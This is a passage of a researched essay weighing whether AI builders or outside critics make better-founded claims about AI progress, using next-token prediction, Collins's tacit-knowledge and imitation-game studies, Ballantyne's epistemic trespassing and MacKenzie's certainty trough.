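# Confident predictions about AI development from people who have not built AI systems

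## What is being claimed, and who counts as a builder

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has come from large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few people have trained such a model, but far more have published opinions about where the technology can go. Many of these opinions are firm, for example that the methods hold no mystery, that progress will stop without some missing ingredient, or that machines with human abilities will arrive in five years or never. Journalists, philosophers, economists, investors and scientists from other fields all make such claims, some sceptical and some very optimistic. How much weight a claim deserves depends on what exactly the speaker is claiming, what evidence that kind of claim needs, and whether building AI systems provides evidence that people cannot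 get another way.

One argument is common enough to be a good test case: *developers train language models to predict the next word; that method is well understood; so more of it cannot produce human-level reasoning.* Tyler Austin Harper published a version in The Atlantic in June 2025, writing that the models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The Argument's 2026 column *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* quotes that line in order to attack it. Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, wrote another version for The Verge. In the passage that beSpacific's *Large language mistake* reproduces, he describes chatbots as finding correlations between words and predicting what should follow a prompt. Riley also adds a premise from neuroscience that the basic argument lacks, that language is not the same thing as intelligence.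 Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presents that premise as the core of his case.

### The example taken apart

"Developers train language models to predict the next word" describes a procedure, and documents can show whether it is correct. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This value is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. This stage is called pretraining. Later stages include instruction tuning, which uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions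 about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as an account of the mechanism but not as a complete account of the finished product, because the later stages change the same weights.

Readers can check this without training a model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their work at the Allen Institute for AI, with data, code and intermediate versions. They pretrained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens, continued on a smaller mix chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then extended it to long documents. They then trained it on worked examples to imitate, on pairs of better and worse answers, and through reinforcement learning on problems, including some whose answers a program can verify. These last three stages took about nine of the 56 days.

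Kelsey Piper, who wrote the column in The Argument, tried to show what the later stages of training change by asking GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with pretraining only, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with invented history. Today's chatbots answer the question, so she concluded that it is false to call them mere next-token predictors. A reader replied under the column that they are next-token predictors at every stage, and that tuning only shifts the predictions. The models do produce text one token at a time, as the reader says, but Piper is right that developers no longer train them for prediction alone. GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as she admits, so tuning accounts for only part of the gap she found. The two also disagree about how much the later stages matter, though neither offers a measurement. Piper credits those stages with almost all of the intelligent behaviour,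 while her reader places almost all of the information in the pretrained model.

"That method is well understood" is a claim about the state of a science. Having a working procedure doesn't establish it, because engineers can know how to run a procedure without knowing why it works or what a larger run will be able to do. Specialists are still trying to explain why deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, works. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that many people regard it as "alchemy" because its successes lack adequate explanations, but acknowledges that parts of it rest on sound statistical theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that pieces of a theory are starting to emerge.

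"So more of it cannot produce human-level reasoning" is a requirement claim, meaning a claim that AI cannot reach some ability without a named ingredient, or will reach it with that ingredient. It does not follow from the two statements before it, even if both are true. A person may know exactly how a system learned and still not know the limits of what it learned. The word "it" is also ambiguous. If "it" means pretraining alone, the conclusion might be true but would matter little, since the chatbots people use have gone through much more than pretraining. If "it" means the whole sequence of training stages, then "predict the next word" was an incomplete description.

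Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use "Justaism" for the habit of calling a model "just" a predictor without saying which capacity it lacks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes arguments about how a model was trained (it saw many descriptions of pain, so its talk of pain proves nothing) from arguments about how it runs (it multiplies matrices, so it cannot have beliefs). The running example starts from a claim about training and concludes that the trained system has a limit on what it can do, and it needs another premise to connect the two.

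Claims about the limits of next-token prediction can be supported with argument. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) starts with the optimists' case. They argue that because the probability of any sequence equals the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it, a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any pattern of text, including reasoning. Pessimists answer that errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this objection misses the main issue, because it concerns how a model produces text and leaves open whether the model learned well. Software that checks for errors and backtracks might correct the mistakes.

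So they looked for a failure in the learning itself. Their task was a simple map in which several separate paths lead out from a centre, and the model had to list the points along the path that ends at a given goal. In standard training, the model sees the correct answer up to each point before it predicts the next, so it can get almost every point right by looking up which one comes after the last. The only hard choice is which path to take at the start, and looking up the next point doesn't help with that. Two quite different model designs failed on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings. This is good evidence that one training objective has a limit on one type of task. It does not establish a limit on human-level reasoning, and the partial fix required only a modest change to the training.

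Claims about whether AI can reason also depend on what "reasoning" means. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026. It also reports the view of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, that such models work by "approximate retrieval" from their training text, closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Both can be true, because "reasoning" can mean getting correct results or following a certain internal process. Performance is evidence of the first, but checking for the second requires looking inside the model, where the evidence is much thinner.

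### Understanding, requirements and dates

Most confident statements about AI development are about how well people understand the present methods, what further progress requires, or when something will happen. The running example contains claims of the first two kinds but no date.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI more finely, into four groups: dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and a last group that includes obstacles and statements about the whole field. Requirement claims can be plans, such as "AI can be built by scanning a human brain", or obstacles, such as the claim that AI needs "a fundamental new understanding of epistemology". Claims about present understanding are not predictions, so they fall outside the scheme and a listener can check them today.

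Skill at one kind of claim is weak evidence of skill at another. A forecaster can extend a trend to a date without knowing what drives it, as Armstrong and colleagues say of Moore's law, the long, regular growth in computing power. A theorist can be sure that an ingredient is missing without knowing whether its discovery will take two years or fifty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says that publishing papers on one type of algorithm does not make a researcher good at judging broad trends across the field.

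### Degrees of hands-on experience

A builder is someone who has trained or engineered the kind of AI system a claim is about. An outside critic is someone, whether enthusiast or sceptic, who makes claims about AI development without that experience. Other people fall between the two, with varying degrees of contact with the technology.

| Experience | What the person has done | What the person sees at first hand |
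|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models | Designed or run training at a leading AI company | Unpublished results, failed runs, models before their release |
| Training smaller models | Run similar stages on a smaller budget, often with public code and data | How data and settings change a model, at that scale |
| Building products | Connected an existing model to tools, search and other software | What a whole system does in use, and where it breaks |
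| Testing | Designed experiments on models that others trained | Where performance holds up and where it fails |
| Using | Given models real tasks | Performance on that person's own kind of work |
| Reading | Followed papers, articles and talks | Published results only |

Even a "smaller" model can take substantial resources to build. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3 on 1,024 specialised processors and put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method. Work at that scale still does not show what happens inside the leading companies, whose methods are trade secrets. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest products.

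Who counts as a builder depends on the claim. For a claim about how language models learn, only people in the top two rows qualify. For a claim about what a finished system can do, the product engineer also qualifies. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Its developers changed the system a great deal without changing the model itself.

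To judge what "she has built AI" means, we therefore need to know what she built and when. A person who wrote chess programs or planning software in the 1990s built AI, but may never have worked on language models. People working in AI at the same time can also be unfamiliar with each other's specialities. In a survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. This suggests that many of them had not read the research on the idea, though they could still have good judgement about it. The term "AI expert" is even broader than "has built AI", since it can include people from other disciplines. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick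 Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which 107 of 170 respondents gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 gave philosophy and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science.

You also can't infer people's opinions about AI from their experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has trained some of the largest models, and The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes him as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* quotes Federico Nanni, a senior research data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, as saying that what models present as reasoning is "still just next-token prediction". Nanni has a technical job, and his claim is close to the running example.

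### Being right and being justified

If progress in language models stops in 2028, well short of human-level reasoning, everyone who asserted the running example will have been right. They may still have lacked good grounds for asserting it.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines an expert as someone who, at a particular time, has enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. By this definition, Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Epistemic trespassing is passing judgement on a field's questions without that field's evidence or skills, and a trespasser who turns out to be right has been lucky. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions beyond their competence, but not to their looking into those questions.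 He also points out that some questions need evidence from several fields. "Can this method produce human-level reasoning?" seems to be one, since it concerns both machine learning and human thought, so an engineer can trespass there as easily as a psychologist.

Calibration is the match between how sure a person says they are and how often they turn out to be right. If someone makes ten claims about AI, each at 90% confidence, good calibration means about nine should come true. If only six do, bad luck could explain the shortfall. But if every claim really had a 90% chance and the claims were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time.

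Overconfidence of this size also scores worse than a noncommittal forecast. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Ten claims at 90% with six true score 0.33. Answering 50% to all ten would have scored 0.25, and answering 60% would have scored 0.24. But calibration can only be measured over a record of predictions, so a listener can't judge it from a person who asserts the running example once, even with great certainty.

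### Three positions

On the question of whose confidence a listener should trust, people divide roughly three ways.

One position is that builders are the best judges of AI development, so people who have trained AI systems have a stronger claim to be believed about it than people who have not. Builders have tacit knowledge that others lack, which is know-how that practitioners cannot fully write down.

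Another claim is that outsiders can judge well if they seriously study the field's evidence and arguments. They may need interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's technical language gained through long contact with practitioners, but they do not need to be able to do the work themselves.

The remaining position is that neither group has justified its confidence. On this view, a builder's certainty about the future of AI deserves as much skepticism as an outside critic's until one of them has a track record that supports it.

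## The case that judging AI development takes building experience

The view that builders judge AI best is based on experience, and in its strongest form it gives no weight to degrees or job titles. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a similar case for science as a whole in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They describe "experience-based experts", people whose work has given them a specialist ability that no certificate records. They add that such people belong to small specialist groups and are not spread through the population. By this standard, a self-taught engineer who has trained language models is an expert on training them, but a distinguished physicist who has only read about them may not be.

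### Know-how that papers leave out

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, and his book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that this knowledge includes the hunches and informed guesses that guide a researcher's exploration. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which an apprentice copies a master and picks up rules that even the master does not explicitly know. If that is right, an outsider cannot get all of this knowledge by interviewing builders, however frank they are, because the builders could not put all of it into words.

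In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) finds tacit knowledge even in school algebra. A teacher can state the rule "change side, change sign", but pupils also have to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for different numbers in different problems. Collins doubts that anyone could write down all such rules.

Collins followed a new piece of equipment from one laboratory to another to see how this kind of knowledge spreads. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser came from a Canadian defence laboratory that he calls Origin. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the electric discharge that should energise the gas evenly tends to collapse into an arc. Origin solved this by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost between about £500 and £2,000, and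 anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or did not.

In the summer of 1971 he asked each laboratory he visited for the names of others building the laser, and he ended up with a list of seven in Britain. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed people at each of the seven, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

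Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. These failures are probably the most useful result for the builders' case, because a good technology journalist is roughly that kind of well-informed go-between.

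In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held a large capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show where to put the capacitor, so people who had only the diagram naturally put this heavy part on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, so its inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser would not work.

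The laser builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the second laboratory could not manage. But another British team had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American team had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

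Collins warns that his example probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Software also gives outsiders more to work from than a laser does, because a team can publish its exact code and data, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, and code leaves less to guesswork than a circuit diagram. But someone who reruns published code still lacks the experience of many earlier runs, including the failed ones, and builders may learn which settings matter from that experience.

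A larger difficulty is that the study measured whether people could build a laser, while the claims in this report are about what a technology can do and why. People could build a laser without understanding much about why it worked. One physicist with a working laser told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, and that they contradicted each other. But the inventors had gone ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Building the laser showed that those confident arguments were wrong, even though it did not explain how the laser worked.

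A dispute about sapphire comes closer to a test of judgement. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which mattered for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts that researchers elsewhere thought the claimed precision impossible, and that American and British laboratories could not reproduce the result. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) reports that Western physicists repeated the measurements in the summer of 1999, about 20 years after the Russians made them. Collins blames at least some of the delay on missing tacit knowledge. Nature's editors were less convinced and called the significance of such knowledge "moot". The doubters were experimental physicists, so if Collins is right, people need experience of the specific technique, and those with only general experience in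 the field can be confidently wrong. That would also weaken the predictions of many people who have built a different kind of AI from the one they are judging.

### What a maker knows

An old idea in philosophy is that a person who makes a thing knows it in a way that an observer cannot. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico put this as *verum ipsum factum*, roughly "the true is the made". Bacon, Hobbes and Kant also debated it. Some philosophers have taken the idea to mean that people can know only what they make, while others have treated it as an account of how people come to know anything at all.

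Plato took the opposite view. According to *A Defence of Constructionism* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, Plato ranked the weaver's knowledge of a shuttle above that of the carpenter who made it, and the horseman's knowledge of reins above the cobbler's. Floridi suggests that anyone who agrees test the idea when their car breaks down. But he thinks Plato was right to value both kinds of knowledge, and cites a dialogue in which Plato briefly says that people need to know both how to make a thing and how to use it. Both kinds seem to matter for AI too. A lawyer who has drafted contracts with a chatbot for a year may know more about its performance at that task than its developers do.

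In *What a maker's knowledge could be*, Floridi (2016) uses a game of chess to work out what makers have that other people lack. Alice moves her king's pawn two squares. Bob watches her, then tells Carol, who is in another room. All three now have the same information, but each accounts for it differently. Carol has only Bob's message, Bob saw the move, and Alice made it as part of her plan for the opening. Alice does not need to look at the board to know that the pawn has moved, just as someone who has put two spoons of sugar in their coffee does not need to taste it to know that it is sweet. Floridi calls this *ab anteriori* knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person gains of a fact by making it true.

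AI developers have this kind of knowledge about much of their work. They know what data they chose, when they stopped a training run and what they intend to try next. Knowing their plans should help them with short-term predictions, since they can partly make those predictions come true.

Alice's case is simple, though, because her move has one obvious result, which she intended, and Floridi assumes that she succeeds. Developers choose a training procedure without choosing each ability of the resulting model. They have to test the model to find out what it can do, which makes them observers like Bob. Maker's knowledge therefore gives builders more authority about how they trained a model than about what it can do. It gives them even less authority about whether any future model could reason as people do, because nobody has yet made that true or false.

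### What builders see before anyone else

Builders could write down much of what they know but have not published it. Collins reports, for example, that Origin first operated the TEA laser early in 1968 and had a more sophisticated version by that autumn, but both stayed classified for two years. When Origin announced the device early in 1970, no other laboratory had run such a laser above about half of atmospheric pressure. A physicist who argued in 1969 that a gas laser could not work at full atmospheric pressure would have been wrong, even though all the public evidence supported her. People who read the science news were about two years behind the builders, and those who waited for the first formal journal article, in June 1970, were nearly two and a half years behind.

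An outside critic of AI could be in the same position, reasoning well from everything AI companies have published and still being out of date. The laser's two-year lead doesn't show how far ahead AI companies are today. Outsiders can usually measure such a lead only after those who hold it decide to publish, so they must judge without knowing how much they are missing.

Published papers do not always teach readers what builders know. A member of Origin told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists welcomed visitors and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask could easily miss important details. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins also found that laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers, because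 the lasers might work on only one day in five. Some copies may have failed because builders withheld things they could have explained, which complicates Collins's argument about tacit knowledge.

Builders see failures that outsiders may never hear about. Suppose a company tries a new training method in twenty runs and describes only the three that succeed. Readers may conclude that the method is reliable, while the company's engineers know that it worked 15% of the time. If the company instead keeps its best results secret, readers may think that the method has stalled when it has not.

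Access to unpublished results is a strong reason to listen to the people who have it, but it is different from building experience. A lawyer or board member at an AI company may see an unreleased model's test results without ever having trained a model. An engineer who left the company three years ago has building experience but no longer has access, and an engineer at a university may never have had it. Unpublished results also help a lot with questions about next year's models but much less with questions about the next thirty years. Listeners also can't check what builders say about results nobody else has seen, which matters because builders often have an interest in how the public sees their work.

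### Trespassing on other fields

Even if every AI company published everything, outsiders might lack the skill to interpret it. In his account of epistemic trespassing, Ballantyne argues that expertise requires more than evidence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

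Most trespassing is less obvious than Pauling's. It often involves what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A specialist in one of these fields can have an answer but lack the evidence from the others, the skills to interpret it, or both.

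Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are in this position have a reason to be less confident, because they reached their answer in an unreliable way, even if it may still be true. He considers the objection that one good method is enough. For example, a mechanic who has run a quick, reliable test on an engine can reasonably skip a second test that takes hours. But the mechanic knows that the quick test is sufficient, while people who know that a question is hybridized have reason to doubt that their own field's methods are.

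Ballantyne allows that a trespasser may stay confident with a good enough defence, and he examines three. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This works against astrology, which he dismisses without training in it. A critic could try the same defence on machine learning by arguing that the field's results are mostly hype. But the critic would need to know the field quite well to show that, and might then no longer be trespassing.

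Trespassers might also defend themselves by saying that their own field has already settled the question. A neuroscientist, for example, might hold that brain research proves language models cannot think. Ballantyne replies that someone with such decisive evidence should be able to explain why informed people are still arguing.

He spends most time on the defence that skills carry over from one field to another, which he tests against psychological experiments. In one, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. The old and new tasks were almost the same, and skills often fail to transfer when tasks differ more. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.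 People also apply skills where they do not belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number.

Ballantyne concludes that trespassers rarely know that their skills have transferred, because they have no record of good judgement in the new field. Even if their skills transfer, they still lack the field's evidence. He also expects many trespassers not to notice the problem, since people who know little about a subject tend to be poor judges of how little they know. He recommends that they either acquire the missing expertise or give confident answers only to questions their own field can settle. He does not say how far their confidence should fall.

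Ballantyne's argument is a serious criticism of someone who confidently claims that next-word prediction can never produce human-level reasoning but has never studied how models learn. However, Ballantyne writes about experts who make judgments outside their own fields, and he sets aside people with no special expertise. Using his argument against journalists or investors extends it, though the same worry about missing evidence and skills seems to apply to them.

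### Builders trespass too

Ballantyne's standard is just as demanding for builders. Expertise in machine learning is probably enough to predict whether a change to the training data will make a model better at arithmetic. How AI will affect employment is a hybridized question, because the answer also depends on what employers will pay for, how workers respond and what governments allow. Forecasts of AI several decades from now also depend on investment, energy supplies and politics. An engineer who predicts mass unemployment within ten years may understand the models very well and still lack an economist's evidence and skills.

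Builders could try the same defences, but they would face the same difficulties. They might say that economists have nothing useful to add, but they would have to know some economics to show it. They might say that the steady improvement of their models settles the question, but it does not show how quickly hospitals will adopt them. Or they might say that technical ability carries over to social forecasting, but labour markets differ from language models far more than one kind of language model differs from another. Without a record of successful forecasts, builders have no better reason than Pauling had to assume that their skill transfers.

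Ballantyne's account therefore supports the view that builders judge best only on questions that machine learning alone can answer. On many of the questions the public cares about most, it implies that both builders and outside critics should be less confident. A builder may still know more than a casual critic, having half of the relevant evidence where the critic has almost none, but half is not enough for a confident answer.

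Builders can stay within their expertise by making conditional claims. An engineer can say what a model is likely to do if the computing power used to train it grows tenfold, and leave it to economists to say whether anyone will pay for that. Ballantyne counts such claims as part of an expert's own field. Outsiders can likewise take a technical advance as given and work out its effects, such as what would happen to wages if AI could do most office work.

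Ballantyne objects only to confident answers, so outsiders can still investigate AI, and some investigators acquire the expertise they lacked. For instance, when people claimed that neuroscience had disproved free will, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it implied. People who cannot do that can work with someone from the other field. Ballantyne thinks an outsider has more reason to believe an answer after a colleague with the missing evidence and skills has examined it and found it sound, even if the outsider hasn't learned to do the colleague's work.

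## The case that outsiders can judge without building

People who think outsiders can judge AI well point out that managers of large technical projects have to make decisions about work they could not do themselves, and that scientists often review papers on experiments they could not run. They argue that long study and conversation with practitioners can prepare someone who has never trained a model to judge the technology, though they do not claim that all opinions about AI are worth the same.

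### Fluency without practice

Collins and Evans, whose work on experience supports the builders' case, also supply the main idea behind the outsiders' case. They asked how far people without formal qualifications should take part in technical decisions, since governments often have to decide before scientists agree. In answering, they distinguished interactional expertise, the fluency that comes from long contact with a field, from contributory expertise, the ability to do its work.

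*A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) traces how the idea of interactional expertise changed. In 2002 Collins and Evans required only that someone with this expertise know enough to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They later made language central, and proposed that someone can become as fluent as practitioners just by talking to them. They do not think reading is enough, because a field's spoken language carries assumptions that nobody writes down. The learner has to spend months or years in the practitioners' company, moving from interview questions to ordinary conversation. One sign of success is that practitioners become interested in what the learner can tell them about their own field.

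If this is right, people who never build anything can pick up some of a field's tacit knowledge. That is compatible with Collins's study of the TEA laser. He does not think conversation alone would let anyone build a laser, but it could let them follow what laser builders were arguing about.

The idea came out of a dispute about AI, which Collins describes in notes to a chapter on his own expertise. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence unless they had bodies with which to experience the world as people do. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation. Collins thinks both were partly right. In his view, a society needs members who can play tennis before it can have a language of tennis, but one person could learn that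 language, and in principle all the practical nuances of the game, just by talking to players.

Some experiments support Collins. Blind people who pretend to be sighted when questioned by sighted judges do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind. He thinks this is because blind people spend their lives among sighted people who talk about what they see, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people.

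### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also tested the idea on himself. He had followed physicists' search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, since 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus.

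*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes an earlier test, which *Nature* reported in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions. Another physicist from the field answered them, and so did Collins, who is not a physicist. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the physicist. According to Plaisance and Kennedy, Evans failed the same kind of test. They say he knew a lot about the subject but had never spent time among the people who worked on it.

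In 2015, after several years of much less contact, Collins tried again with a more demanding design. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. One asked whether physicists could separate the overlapping signals of two pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. Another asked how a laser ten times more powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. This time nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers read the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so each person could score at most 32.

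| Who answered | Mark from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Mark from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Mark from 2 other social scientists | Mark from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

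The specialists gave Collins almost the same mark as they gave their own colleagues. They gave the astronomers and astrophysicists only two points more than the social scientists, although at least one of the astronomers and astrophysicists had attended seminars on the subject and read its papers for review committees. Years of conversation with specialists seem to have helped more than a career in a neighbouring science.

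The social scientists with no special knowledge scored every group between 17 and 20. They found specialists and well-read amateurs about equally convincing, which is a problem for outsiders listening to a debate about AI.

These were small tests of one unusually dedicated sociologist, who had helped invent the concept he was testing. They show that an outsider can become fluent in a hard technical field, but they provide little evidence of how many do.

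### From fluency to judgement

Both games used questions whose answers a specialist could recognise as right or wrong. Nobody can yet mark an answer to "can language models reach human-level reasoning?" that way. A person might talk exactly like a machine-learning researcher and still have poor judgement about where the field is going.

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, raises a related objection. The game excluded mathematical questions, on the grounds that physicists do not do mathematics when they sit in meetings or referee papers. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a fluent sociologist would, because general experience of doing physics must help.

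The 2015 game provides some evidence on that last point, because Collins later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19, which is close to random. Collins's own marks separated the specialists from the astronomers by ten points. So general training in physics did not reliably help people recognise who knew this field. However, marking short answers is much easier than refereeing a paper, which may require checking a calculation. An outsider who cannot follow the statistics in a paper on AI is at a disadvantage, even if they can discuss the field fluently.

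Collins answers the general objection by arguing that people already trust this kind of judgement. Like Collins, peer reviewers and project managers assess work that they do not do. This shows that institutions rely on interactional expertise, though they could be wrong to do so.

A more persuasive reply is that outsiders have changed how experts work. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned the language of medical research and used it to challenge the rules for drug trials. Researchers assumed that doctors could not ethically prescribe a drug until it had been shown to be safe. The activists answered that patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment might reasonably accept serious side effects, and researchers changed the trials. Plaisance and Kennedy suspect that these activists would have failed an imitation game, because they openly criticized the medical establishment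 and many had no academic training. They worry that the game rewards people for sounding like everyone else in the field, and argue that outsiders should instead be judged by whether practitioners learn something from talking with them.

The activists had a good argument, but it was partly about which risks are acceptable, and they were not forecasting which drugs would work. Their success is stronger evidence that outsiders can find a field's bad assumptions than that they can predict its results. Outsiders who are fluent in a field can follow its arguments, but they need other evidence, such as a record of accurate forecasts, to show that they judge open questions well. Builders need such evidence too, since training a model does not test a person's judgement about the next decade. Some generalist forecasters have built such records with no training in the fields they forecast.

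### The certainty trough

The builders' case assumes that people closer to a technology have better-founded confidence in it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of only one technology, nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that confidence did not rise with closeness to the technology.

The engineers who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were often less sure of it than the people who relied on it. People who were hostile to the missiles, or committed to a rival such as bomber aircraft, were also very doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, at the committed users, and this dip is the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, says that several pieces of research suggest this pattern, but he presents it as a schematic drawing, not a curve fitted to measurements.

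If AI follows the same pattern, the engineers who train models have many doubts about them, while executives, investors and enthusiastic customers have few. That would help outsiders explain why confident promotion of AI is weak evidence, even from inside an AI company. It would also give them a reason to listen carefully to the engineers.

The trough supports outside critics less than it may seem to, because it measures how much people doubt the technology, not how much they doubt their own opinions. A supporter of bombers could strongly doubt that a missile would hit its target and still be certain that the missile programme was a mistake. Someone who says that language models can never reason has no confidence in the models but a great deal in that claim. Nothing in MacKenzie's pattern suggests that such confidence in one's own opinion is well founded.

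*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from an academic reading group, objects that the graph mixes up politics with distance from the engineering. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue and also favoured spending on bombers. The post argues that doubts like his had as much to do with politics as with distance, so a single line from near to far is misleading. The same objection would apply to AI, where an investor in a rival approach and a novelist worried about copyright may both be sceptical for reasons unrelated to their distance from the engineering.

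Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate a model's producers from its users, because people in several places had contributed to it. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify a model's faults, which supports outsiders more than MacKenzie's result does. But these users were scientists in regular contact with the modellers, and many of them knew the atmosphere well. The closest parallels in AI are probably people who test models or use them every day in skilled work.

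No one seems to have tested the trough directly among people involved in AI. Between 2017 and 2019, Vassilis Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 specialists in Britain who worked on AI development, as part of a study of how expectations about the technology form. Testing the trough would require asking engineers, promoters and opponents the same questions and comparing how sure they were. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to treat the trough as a warning about promoters, but not as a finding about AI.

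### Interests and selection

Builders have financial reasons to be optimistic about their systems. AI companies pay them, and those companies can raise money more easily if investors expect much more capable systems. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether builders would be as confident if they worked elsewhere.

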